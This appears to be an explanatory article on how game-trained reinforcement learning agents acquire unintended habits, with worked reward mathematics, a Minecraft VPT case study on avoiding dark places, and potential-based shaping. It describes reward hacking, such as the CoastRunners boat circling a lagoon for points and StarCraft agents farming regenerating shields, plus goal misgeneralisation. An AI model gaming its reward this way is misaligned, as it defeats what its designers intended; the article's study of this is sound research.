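# Unintended habits and biases in AI agents trained in games

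## How a game trains an agent, and where unintended habits come from

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and training improves its choices. Researchers have long trained agents in video games. Games keep score and limit the agent to a known set of moves, and researchers can restart them as often as they like. Learning from reward still works well under these conditions, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026). Agents trained this way have reached expert play in Go, StarCraft and Dota 2.

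They have also picked up unintended habits. One agent steered a boat in circles for points instead of finishing the race, and another ran to the right instead of collecting a coin. A quirk is a stable learned tendency that the designers did not intend and the task does not require. Explaining quirks requires a little background in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error and makes actions that lead to more reward more likely.

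### Observation, action, reward

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, often just the pixels on the screen, and picks an action. The game then advances one step and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The reward is calculated by the reward function, a rule the designers wrote beforehand, and it is the only signal that carries information about what they want. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, reduce any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour to these three signals: observation, action and reward.

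An episode is one run of the game, from a start state to death, success or a time limit. The game then resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended, though the agent keeps what it has learned. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent at the company OpenAI to play Minecraft, a game of mining and building in a world of blocks, using about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. Episode length can affect which habits an agent learns, because a habit that would only cause problems in the eleventh minute does not reduce the reward this agent receives.

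Training aims at the sum of the rewards to come, not just the next one. The usual version of that sum discounts later rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, each R is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a route loses the agent one point on the next step, brings nothing on the step after and gains ten points on the third. The return is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, so the route is worth taking. If the ten points come on the thirtieth step instead, they add only about 0.47 and the return falls to −0.53, so an agent that could stay put for zero reward does better to stay put. With γ at 0.99, the same ten points would add about 7.5, and the route would be worth taking again. When an agent refuses a small loss that leads to a large gain, its discount rate may be the reason.

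The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In most current agents, it is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Many training methods also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* explains that the value of a situation is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. The low value of a pit therefore lowers the value of the corridor that leads to it.

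A worked example by Sutton and Barto shows how a harmless place can come to look bad. Their agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. It loses no points for standing in the bottom row, but every cell there has a negative value, between −1.2 and −2.0, because its random moves sometimes bump it into the edge. A policy that never walked into walls would lose no points in that row.

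Agents have to estimate these values from experience, in the simplest case by averaging the returns that followed each visit to a place. The average approaches the true value only with many visits. If the agent starts avoiding a place after a few bad visits, it stops collecting evidence about that place, and a mistaken estimate can go uncorrected.

### Extra rewards and human examples

Many games reward the real objective so rarely that an agent hardly ever reaches it by trial and error. A reward may also come long after the actions that earned it, or score a whole run without showing which decisions helped. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats all of these as reasons for slow learning. Designers respond with reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps. For example, Baker and colleagues wanted their agent to make a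 diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient human more than 20 minutes. They rewarded the agent for each item along the way, with larger rewards towards the end of the sequence.

The agent may collect the intermediate rewards without ever reaching the objective. Sutton and Barto would reward a chess agent only for winning, because one that earns points for captures might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

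One form of shaping avoids this problem. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that designers can give every situation s a score φ(s) and add a reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for each move from s to a new situation s′ without changing the best policy. If γ is 1, for example, an agent gains three points by walking from a spot with score 2 to a spot with score 5 and loses three by walking back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. The experiments in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) rely on this result to keep their own shaping from changing the best policy.

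Most improvised bonuses lack this guarantee. A one-time bonus for a milestone does not accumulate, but it can still change which route scores best. A bonus on every step is worse, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), because the agent can score more by delaying the end of the episode. Each extra reward term also gives the policy something new to exploit, which is why the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) rates sparse rewards as harder to hack.

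Sutton and Barto point out in a footnote that the agent's starting policy is a better place than the reward for advice on how to play. Human play can supply that policy, and Minecraft shows why it is useful. Baker and colleagues had their agent use a mouse and keyboard, as people do. With those controls, collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing the tree. They put the chance that a naive random policy succeeds at one in 2⁶⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion, and reinforcement learning from a random start earned almost no reward.

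The researchers first trained a network to imitate the players in about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained it further on videos of early play, and finally trained it with rewards. The agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. During the reward stage, they also penalised the agent for drifting away from the policy it had learned by imitation. Without that penalty progress stalled, probably because the agent lost skills before it could use them to earn rewards.

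Imitation is still common. The agent in *NitroGen* (2026) learned from 40,000 hours of gameplay video covering more than 1,000 games. Luo and colleagues describe Gamer, an agent that learned first from recorded play and then from rewards. Its success on two side quests held out from training rose from 34% and 48% after a first round of recorded play to 80% and 84% after the reward stage. The rewards may account for only part of that rise, because Gamer also trained on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in between. Luo and colleagues also note that demonstrations carry over the uneven skill of the people who made them. When an agent trained this way does something strange, the cause may be the recorded play and not the reward.

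### Three ways in for a quirk

The reward may not match the objective. Designers can score only what the game lets them measure, so they often settle for a proxy that coincides with what they want in training but can diverge from it later. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward. They proved that across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of reward functions meets this standard only if one of the two is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. The theorem does not mean that any particular agent will go wrong, since training explores only some policies, and useful unhackable pairs exist for limited sets of them. Still, a proxy is not safe just because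 it looks close to the objective.

An agent can also develop an unintended habit under a good reward if the training data fit two explanations of that reward equally well. If the treasure is always in a red room, going to the treasure and going to the red room earn the same score, so the reward never favours the goal the designers intended. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that which goal the agent learns depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including its random starting values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect the proxy, here the red room, to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because it may rely on simpler features or occur more often.

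A few training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may not be enough to prevent this. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary reward maximisation can leave an agent with the wrong goal when such levels are rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and only one level in a thousand distinguishes heading for the red room from heading for the treasure. A policy that always heads for the red room loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible average score can end with this policy. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

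Further training does not reliably remove an unintended habit. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then trained copies of them to reach a second object. They tested the agents in mazes with various pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second object did not have. The mazes were simple and both training stages were short, so the finding is weak evidence of how long a preference would last in a large game.

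Finally, the agent may misperceive the game. Its observations can leave out part of the game's true state, and its network has learned to distinguish only some of the things that do appear on the screen. An agent that has learned to smash barrels may attack a stout shopkeeper in a brown coat because he looks like a barrel. Brown and Young saw a milder effect in their mazes, where training on one feature could raise or lower the value that agents placed on another. Misperception can overlap with ambiguous training data, since a network may fail to tell two sights apart because the difference never mattered in training. Changing only the object's appearance is one way to check whether misperception is the cause.

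### Three kinds of failure

An imaginary farming game, whose designers want carrots in the barn, is enough to separate the terms that researchers use for what goes wrong.

- Reward hacking is earning high reward as written while failing at what the designers wanted. The game pays for every carrot pulled up, so the agent replants and pulls the same carrot all day while the barn stays empty.
- Goal misgeneralisation is competently pursuing the wrong objective in a new situation although the training reward was correct. The game pays for carrots in the barn, which was red on every training farm, and on a farm with a blue barn the agent takes all its carrots to a red henhouse.
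- Capability failure is acting incompetently in a new situation. On a farm under snow, the agent walks into a fence until time runs out.

Some people use "reward misgeneralisation" loosely for both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, which hides the question of whether the reward was at fault.

The word "goal" in these definitions describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues require the agent's behaviour to amount to doing some task well, but they do not assume that the network contains a representation of a goal or a desire to reach it. They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it isn't, the case counts as a capability failure.

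One of their agents shows both outcomes. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner capably through a landscape full of obstacles. It scored worse than when it was stuck, and far worse than a policy that acts at random.

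### When a habit counts as a quirk

A habit is a quirk only if it persists where it no longer earns reward or no longer serves the intended task. An agent that keeps away from lava may look timid, but it is playing well, because the lava would kill it. The deliveries to the henhouse meet the first condition because they earn no reward. The second condition is needed for the agent that pulls the same carrot all day, which keeps earning reward but does nothing to fill the barn.

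An experiment by Shah and colleagues applies this test in a small grid game. An agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which would destroy one monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense, then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters well before the end, but it kept collecting the now useless shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Collecting shields was good play until the monsters were gone, when it became a quirk. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had therefore encountered grids without monsters, played almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

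The agent in that game could see the whole grid, so it could see that there were no monsters. A fair test has to give the agent similar evidence that a danger is absent. If an experimenter made the lava harmless without changing how it looked, an agent that kept avoiding it would be acting sensibly given everything it had observed. The avoidance would count as a quirk only if it continued after the agent had touched the lava many times without harm.

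## Minecraft agents and the avoidance of dark places

Monsters in Minecraft appear in the dark, and they often reach a player who has not seen them coming. Darkness itself does no damage, unlike lava, but an agent that learns from damage may still start to avoid dark places in general, including those where nothing can hurt it.

There is little evidence that any agent has learned to avoid dark places. In 2025, a research team retrained VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, to survive and explore, and reported that it adjusted its behaviour to day and night. Nobody seems to have tested such an agent in places that are both dark and safe. The habit could arise from the game's rules and the team's rewards, and experiments in simpler settings show how strongly an agent's caution depends on the reward it loses by dying.

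### Where monsters appear

Every spot in Minecraft has a light level between 0 and 15, which comes from the sky and from glowing blocks such as torches. Before version 1.18, monsters could appear where the light from blocks was 7 or less, according to the bug tracker of Mojang, the game's developer. In a November 2021 update, Mojang (2021) restricted them to complete darkness, so that players could make a cave safe by lighting it. The new limit of 0 applies to light from blocks, according to the changelog for the game's Java edition. Light from the sky keeps monsters away as it did before. It reaches 15 at noon in clear weather and falls to 4 at midnight, low enough for monsters to appear in the open. Deep caves never get light from the sky.

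A torch gives off light of level 14, which drops by one with each block of distance. Before the change, this light kept monsters from appearing within six blocks of the torch, and now it keeps them from appearing within 13. A corner ten blocks from a torch is equally dim in both versions, but monsters can appear there only in the older one. If an agent learned to avoid such corners in the older game and kept avoiding them in the newer one, the update would have made a useful habit unnecessary.

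VPT probably learned under the older rule, since its builders, Baker and colleagues, found its training videos with search terms such as "minecraft survival guide 1.16".

### An agent trained to survive

The survival team started from a version of VPT that had already learned, through rewards, to make a diamond pickaxe. It trained this agent further with a new reward function:

| Event | Reward |
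|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Entering a new area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Discovering a new biome (a type of landscape, such as desert) | 100 |
| Each point of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

The reward for staying alive is tiny. At one step per tick, the game's smallest unit of time, surviving a night of 10,000 ticks earns 2 points, the same as walking into one new area. The penalty for one death cancels out the reward for surviving 1.5 million steps, or about 21 hours of play. Any caution the agent learns must therefore come from the penalties.

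Exploring all of a cave with 20 new areas earns 40 points, and dying loses 300. Ignoring later rewards, the trip is worth making only if it adds less than 40/300, or about 13%, to the risk of death. If the agent would otherwise have earned another 200 points before the end of the episode, dying loses it 500 points in all and the limit falls to 8%. A cave that also leads to a new biome earns 140 points, which raises the limit to 47%, again ignoring later rewards. An agent that refuses an ordinary cave with a 15% risk of death is therefore acting correctly under this reward function.

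The agent might also avoid the cave because exploring it earns no reward, regardless of danger. If the program counts new areas on a flat map, as their size of 4 by 4 blocks suggests, a cave beneath ground the agent has already crossed doesn't count as new.

After training, the agent could reach unexplored areas, avoid drowning, falls and monsters at night, and adjust its behaviour to the time of day. The team judged it clearly better than the original agent at crossing terrain and at detecting and avoiding monsters. These results do not show whether the agent responded to monsters or to darkness, since the two occur together every night. The team also did not have time to search exhaustively for misaligned behaviour. It discussed four patterns, two of which it had observed and two of which were hypotheses.

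### How darkness could get a value of its own

VPT receives a 128 by 128 pixel image and keeps some memory of earlier ones. The image shows nothing behind the agent and little of what is in the dark ahead, so a passage with a monster a few steps away can look the same as an empty one. Unless VPT's memory contains something that distinguishes the two, the value function gives both the same estimate, an average of what has followed such views.

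Suppose, for illustration, that an unseen monster attacks soon after 10% of dark views and 1% of bright ones, that an attack does 3 points of damage, and that one attack in five is fatal. Under the rewards above, an attack loses the agent 6 + 0.2 × 300 = 66 points on average. This risk lowers the value of a dark view by 6.6 points and that of a bright view by 0.66. The difference equals the reward for about three new areas, so the agent should take a bright path over a dark one unless the dark one leads to at least three more new areas, even when it can see no monster on either.

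An agent that estimates dark places to be dangerous is right on average, but some dark places are safe. Minecraft does not create monsters within 24 blocks of a player, so someone can wait out the night in total darkness by digging a hole just big enough to stand in and closing it, as many people do on their first night. An agent that never tries this won't learn that it works.

Agents could also learn to avoid the dark for reasons other than damage. Intrinsic rewards can make agents seek or avoid dark rooms, and VPT first learned by imitating people, who light up caves and hide at night. But VPT also had to go underground for iron and diamonds, so the agent that the survival team started with had received many of its rewards in the dark.

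### Why the agent sees so little of the night

The survival team noticed that its agent would get too little practice at night. Agents die more often at night, and the game restarts in daytime after each death, so daytime is overrepresented in the training data.

The size of this bias depends on how long the agent survives. Suppose a day has 12,000 ticks and a night 10,000, leaving out dusk and dawn. Suppose also that the agent never dies by day and survives for an average of 2,000 ticks at night, with the same risk at every tick. If every life starts at dawn, it contains about 12,000 ticks of day and 2,000 of night, so about 14% of the agent's experience is at night. For an agent that never died, the share would be 45%.

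To correct this, the team started 70% of episodes at night and 30% by day. The average life still includes 2,000 ticks of night, because the agent dies only at night, but much less daytime. If starting times are spread evenly, about a fifth of the lives that start at night survive until morning and then last through a full day, so lives that start at night average 2,400 ticks of day. Lives that start by day average about 6,000. The overall average is 0.7 × 2,400 + 0.3 × 6,000 = 3,480 ticks of day, and the share of night rises to 2,000/5,480, or about 36%.

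The remedy also lets the agent reach the end of the night more often. When every life starts at dawn, fewer than 1% of lives last until the next morning, compared with about 14% with the new starting times. An agent that almost never reaches the morning has little chance to learn that hiding until then is worthwhile.

However, more practice at night does not teach the agent to tell darkness apart from danger, because the additional nights are as full of monsters as the earlier ones. The agent gets a better estimate of how dangerous an ordinary night is but learns nothing about dark places without monsters. If it also starts those nights with no tools, as players do in a new game, it mostly experiences darkness when it is least prepared.

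The agent may have had even less experience of night before the survival team took it over. Baker and colleagues used ten-minute (12,000-tick) episodes, and a new Minecraft world starts in the morning. Unless they changed the clock, their episodes ended around dusk, so nothing that happens on the surface at night affected the rewards.

### An agent that kept dying at night

In another experiment, the team started from the same trained version of VPT but rewarded it only for collecting items. Common items such as dirt and sand earned 1 point each, coal and planks 5, and rare materials 25. The team gave no reward for eating, building shelters or avoiding damage, but hoped the agent would learn to survive anyway because dying would stop it from collecting items.

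The agent gathered items well, but it kept dying of hunger or at night and never learned to protect itself. Any caution VPT had learned from human players was too weak to keep the agent alive.

Discounting is one possible explanation. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), another project that retrained VPT with rewards, used a discount rate of 0.999 per step, though the survival team's rate may have differed. At that rate, an item that the agent could collect after a night of 10,000 ticks would count at dusk for less than a twenty-thousandth of its full value, so the next day's items would give the agent almost no reason to build a shelter. A penalty of 300 points for a death 1,000 ticks away would still count for about 110 points, which would give the agent a strong reason to build one.

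The difference between the two agents fits the idea that a penalty for dying teaches caution at night. However, the survival agent was also rewarded for exploring and, by design, had more practice at night, so the comparison is not controlled.

The team suspected that behaviour such as building shelters may be "effectively unlearnable" through ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations or carefully staged rewards. One failed attempt is weak evidence for such a broad claim. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 automatically generated Minecraft tasks improved an agent's spatial skills, even in other simulated worlds and real settings. Those tasks trained spatial skills rather than survival, but they show that rewards can teach a Minecraft agent a lot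 when the training is varied enough.

The team's other explanation, that its starting agent was too specialised, is more convincing. *GROOT* (2023), which compared several Minecraft agents, supports this. The version of VPT trained to obtain diamonds had lost most of its other abilities, and it first looked for trees wherever the researchers placed it.

### Does failed retraining reveal an inner optimiser?

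The team also tried and failed to teach VPT to make an iron sword, in five phases with rewards for different materials. They varied the main settings over several orders of magnitude, but the agent either kept to its old behaviour or wandered at random. The team took this resistance as a sign of a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Here, the goal would be left over from imitating people.

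If that were right, an agent might keep seeking safety from the dark whatever its new rewards were. But simpler explanations fit the same facts. One is that training was short. Each phase ran for 10,000 ticks in ten parallel games, which is at most 100,000 steps, or about eight ten-minute episodes. Baker and colleagues used about 1.3 million episodes. Another is that the team, like Baker and colleagues, penalised the agent for departing from its previous policy. Too strong a penalty would preserve the old behaviour, and too weak a penalty would let the agent's skills fade. The team saw both outcomes.

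The rewards may even have favoured dying. The agent lost 0.1 points every tick and 50 points when it died. Before discounting, an agent with no chance of finding the right material would lose fewer points by dying at once than by surviving for more than 500 ticks, or 25 seconds.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour, reports a similarly mundane problem in an earlier attempt to train VPT. Reinforcement learning from the basic imitation model failed because that model did not craft items, so there was no crafting for rewards to strengthen.

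VPT can be retrained under better conditions. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* trained small modules added to the network and left most of the original network unchanged. It also started the agent near the item it had to collect and gradually weakened the penalty for departing from the old policy. At the rate used, the penalty takes about 690 rounds of training to halve. That is roughly 1.4 million steps, at least 14 times as many as the survival team used in a whole phase. The resulting policies also worked in random worlds, best for cobblestone, which is abundant, and worst for sand.

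To test for an inner optimiser, experimenters could block the agent's usual route to its old goal and see whether it finds a new one. If the agent only keeps doing what it did before, that is not evidence of an inner optimiser, because a network that repeats what it has practised would be expected to do the same.

### Shelters and the price of dying in Crafter

Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, has a similar night, when the player's view shrinks and becomes noisy and more zombies appear. Hafner (2021) introduced the game in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* and trained several agents to play it. The agents earned 1 point the first time they unlocked each of 22 achievements in an episode. They also lost 0.1 points for every health point they lost and gained 0.1 for every one they recovered, but there was no separate penalty for dying.

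One agent, DreamerV2, learned a model of the game and used it to improve its policy. After 50 million steps of training, it hid from zombies at night in caves, sometimes digging its own and closing the entrance with stones. Hafner noticed this by watching the agent play and did not measure how often it happened. It is also unclear whether the agent hid because the picture had turned dark or because zombies had arrived. Still, the observation shows that the same cue can lead to opposite habits, since this agent responded to nightfall by going into caves, which are among the places where monsters appear in Minecraft.

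In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) later measured the effect of penalizing agents for dying. In a faster version of Crafter, they trained one expert agent with the standard reward and another with an extra 10-point penalty for death. They then trained a separate network to imitate each expert's recorded play. Over 100 test episodes of at most 10,000 steps each, the network that imitated the expert without the penalty survived for an average of 324 steps, compared with 7,191 for the network that imitated the expert with the penalty.

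The gap is so large because Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode. When an agent has collected the achievements within its reach, staying alive adds almost nothing to its reward, and dying from full health lowers it by at most 0.9 points. With the penalty, dying lowers it by as much as missing ten achievements. Living longer also raised the imitator's game score from 78 to 98 out of 100, since some achievements require waiting, for example for crops to ripen. Park and colleagues tested only one training run of each imitator, but a twentyfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

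The imitators never received the penalty themselves, but they copied the play of experts that had. They also copied less useful habits. An imitator of an expert that was given an additional reward for collecting items re-crafted tools 39.5 times per episode, compared with 7.6 times for the imitator of the survival expert. A Minecraft agent could likewise learn caution in the dark from recorded play, without ever taking damage itself.

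Park and colleagues also saw their expert build shelters on water when its energy was low, so that it could sleep out of the monsters' reach. This resembles DreamerV2's behavior but is weaker evidence about darkness, because the need to sleep may have prompted the building and the expert received the game's state as numbers instead of images.

### Mice hesitate where agents rush

If hidden attackers reliably made agents cautious, the effect should also appear outside Minecraft. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of caution in an arena full of obstacles. Eight thirsty mice had to reach water while a robot chased them and hit them with puffs of air. The researchers then trained an agent in a simulation of the same arena. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point if the robot caught it. Like the mice, it could not see the robot behind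 obstacles.

| | Mice | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Runs that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% |
| Paths that followed the walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 |

The agent did almost as well as the mice, but it ran straight for the goal. It also needed several puffs of air before it learned to avoid the robot, while the mice avoided it after one. Han and colleagues suggest that agents like this one underrate rare but fatal dangers because the game restarts after each failure in training.

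Discounting may account for part of the rush. If every failed run ends in capture, and waiting is what made the mice more successful, then the agent's runs are worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 points after about seven steps, while runs like those of the mice are worth 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 points after about fourteen. The slower runs are worth more after discounting only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.974. Below that, hurrying is the better policy, so an agent that never waits has learned its task correctly.

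The researchers managed to make the agent more cautious in two steps. They first multiplied the penalty in remembered captures by 200 whenever the agent learned from them again. The agent explored more widely and followed the walls more often, but it still did not wait. They then changed the target that the agent's value estimates are trained to match:

target = r + γ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Varₐ Q(s′, a)]

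Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, Q(s′, a) is the estimated value of taking action a there, and π(s′) is the action that the policy would choose. The new term is the variance, which measures how far apart the estimates for different actions are, and α sets its weight. For example, three actions at a blind corner might have estimated values of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.7, while three actions in an open spot have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The best action is worth 0.9 in both places, but the variance is about 0.43 at the corner and less than 0.01 in the open. With α at 1, the corner therefore counts for about 0.47 and the open spot for about 0.89. The agent learns to avoid situations where a wrong move would lead to a much worse result.

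With both changes, the agent waited at the start of 32.4% of its runs and took 13.89 steps on average, close to the figures for the mice. Han and colleagues warn that a larger weight on the variance may make an agent too cautious. A penalty on variance could make an agent avoid dark places by design, because the agent would assign a lower value to every dark passage where one wrong step might be fatal, even if nothing was there.

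The arena was not dark, and the study concerns attackers hidden by obstacles, but it still gives a reason to doubt that trained agents become timid on their own. An agent with a mild penalty and an ordinary learning method showed less caution than the mice. The mice's behavior was not purely a matter of playing well either, since they kept following the walls after they had mastered the task, which the researchers attributed to instinct.

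### Varying brightness and monsters separately

The missing experiment would let a Minecraft agent choose whether to enter rooms that differ only in brightness and in whether they contain monsters. The same reward would wait in each room. An agent that responds only to monsters and one that responds only to darkness would then behave differently in two of the four:

| Room | Agent that responds to monsters | Agent that responds to darkness |
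|---|---|---|
| Bright, no monsters | enters | enters |
| Bright, monsters | stays out | enters |
| Dark, no monsters | enters | stays out |
| Dark, monsters | stays out | stays out |

A real agent would probably fall somewhere in between, so the experiment should measure how often it enters each room. The researchers would need about 93 runs per room to detect a fall in the entry rate from 70% to 50% by the usual statistical standards. They could turn off natural monster spawning and place monsters by hand. The bright rooms would need a roof, and torches for light, because zombies and skeletons burn in sunlight.

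Darkness also hides things, and an agent may reasonably avoid a room that it cannot see into. Minecraft has a potion that makes dark places look bright without changing where monsters can appear. The experimenters could use it to vary only how a room looks, and could also compare the agent's value estimates at the door of an empty room with and without the potion. A lower estimate without the potion would be direct evidence that the agent assigns a negative value to darkness itself.

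As with the harmless lava, avoiding the dark, empty room would count as a quirk only if the agent still did it after many safe visits. To test this, the researchers would have to start the agent inside such rooms thousands of times, continue training it there without any attacks, and then let it choose again whether to enter one.

Running the same test on several versions of VPT could show where the habit came from. If the version trained only on videos already avoids the dark room, the habit comes from human players. If only the survival agent avoids it, the new rewards or the additional nights are the more likely cause. Training one copy without the penalty for death and another without the night starts would distinguish between these two causes.

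Some of the material for such a study exists. *MultiSTEVE-1s* provides 140 versions of VPT that follow instructions, along with tools for analysing their networks. The randomness in their training differs in controlled ways, so researchers could check whether a preference for bright rooms is stable or an accident of one training run. VPT has confused things that look alike, such as villagers under leaves and tree trunks, and the tools might show whether it also confuses a dark room with a dangerous one. *CraftSight Minecraft*, a collection of labelled pictures from the game, marks dark caves and nearby monsters separately. Researchers could find dark scenes without monsters in it and check whether the agent's network responds to them as it does to an attack.

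## A boat that circles for points instead of finishing the race

The boat's circling is much better established than the avoidance of darkness in Minecraft, because the researchers who trained the agent watched it happen and compared its score with human players' scores. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the case, which is still the usual first example of reward hacking.

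CoastRunners is a browser game about boat racing. Most people understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they used it as the reward and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that come back after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle there and timed its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

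OpenAI did not report how many agents it trained or how many of them found the lagoon, so it is unclear whether the loop was a likely result or a rare one. Dharna and colleagues argue that the layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring. The agent would probably not have circled if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been in slightly different places, so a designer who checked only the scoring rule could have missed the problem.

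### When circling beats finishing

OpenAI did not publish the point values either, but invented numbers are enough to show how the choice depends on the discount rate γ. Say the course takes 1,000 steps and pays r points every 50 steps, and then the race ends. A lap of the lagoon also takes 50 steps and pays p points, and the boat can keep circling forever. The course is worth as much as an endless supply of r points every 50 steps, minus everything that would have come after step 1,000. Circling is therefore better when

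p > r(1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)

Without discounting, the right-hand side is zero, so any loop that scores points eventually earns more than finishing the race. With γ at 0.999, a lap has to earn more than 63% of what the course earns in the same time. With γ at 0.99, points after the first few hundred steps barely count, so the lagoon has to earn points almost as fast as the course.

The obvious repair is a bonus of B points for crossing the finish line. Circling is then better only when

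p > r(1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰) + Bγ⁹⁵⁰(1 − γ⁵⁰)

If the course pays 30 points every 50 steps and the lagoon pays 36, the numbers come out as follows:

| Discount rate | Points per lap needed to beat the course, without a bonus | Finish bonus needed to beat a lap of 36 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.0 | about 213,000 |
| 0.999 | 19.0 | about 900 |
| 0.9999 | 2.9 | about 7,300 |

The bonus for finishing has to be enormous for a short-sighted agent, because the finish line is too far away to count for much. It also has to be large for a far-sighted agent, which gives up many more laps by finishing. A time limit caps the points from circling but may not be enough. If the game stops after 10,000 steps and the agent does not discount future rewards, circling earns 7,200 points. All the targets on the course together are worth only 600, so the bonus still has to exceed 6,600. Targets that stayed down after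 being hit would solve the problem without such a large bonus, because the agent could collect the lagoon's points only once.

A similar loop appeared in the strategy game StarCraft II. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about agents that earned rewards for damaging enemy units and their shields. Units from one of the game's factions have shields that recover over time. The agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

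### Bonuses that cancel out

In CoastRunners the loop came with the game's own score. Designers who add rewards of their own can avoid creating new loops by using the form of shaping that Ng and colleagues proved harmless in 1999:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the score, or potential, of a situation, and the agent moves from s to s′. Over a run from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

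Each potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent started, so the bonuses change every policy's return equally and don't affect which policy is best.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, derives the same result for single actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. It equals the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over what might happen:

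Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with R + F as the reward and Q* − Φ as the value. The bonus lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking does not change. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

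A loop through three places, A, B and C, shows the difference from a plain bonus. Let the potentials be 0, 3 and 6, let the plain bonus be 3 points for reaching B or C, and let γ be 0.9:

| Move | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Discounted total for one lap | 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 | 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0 |

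With the plain bonus, endless laps are worth 5.7/(1 − 0.9³), or about 21 points, so the agent would turn down an immediate prize of 20 points to keep circling. With the potential-based bonus, the agent loses exactly as much on the way back to A as it gained on the way out.

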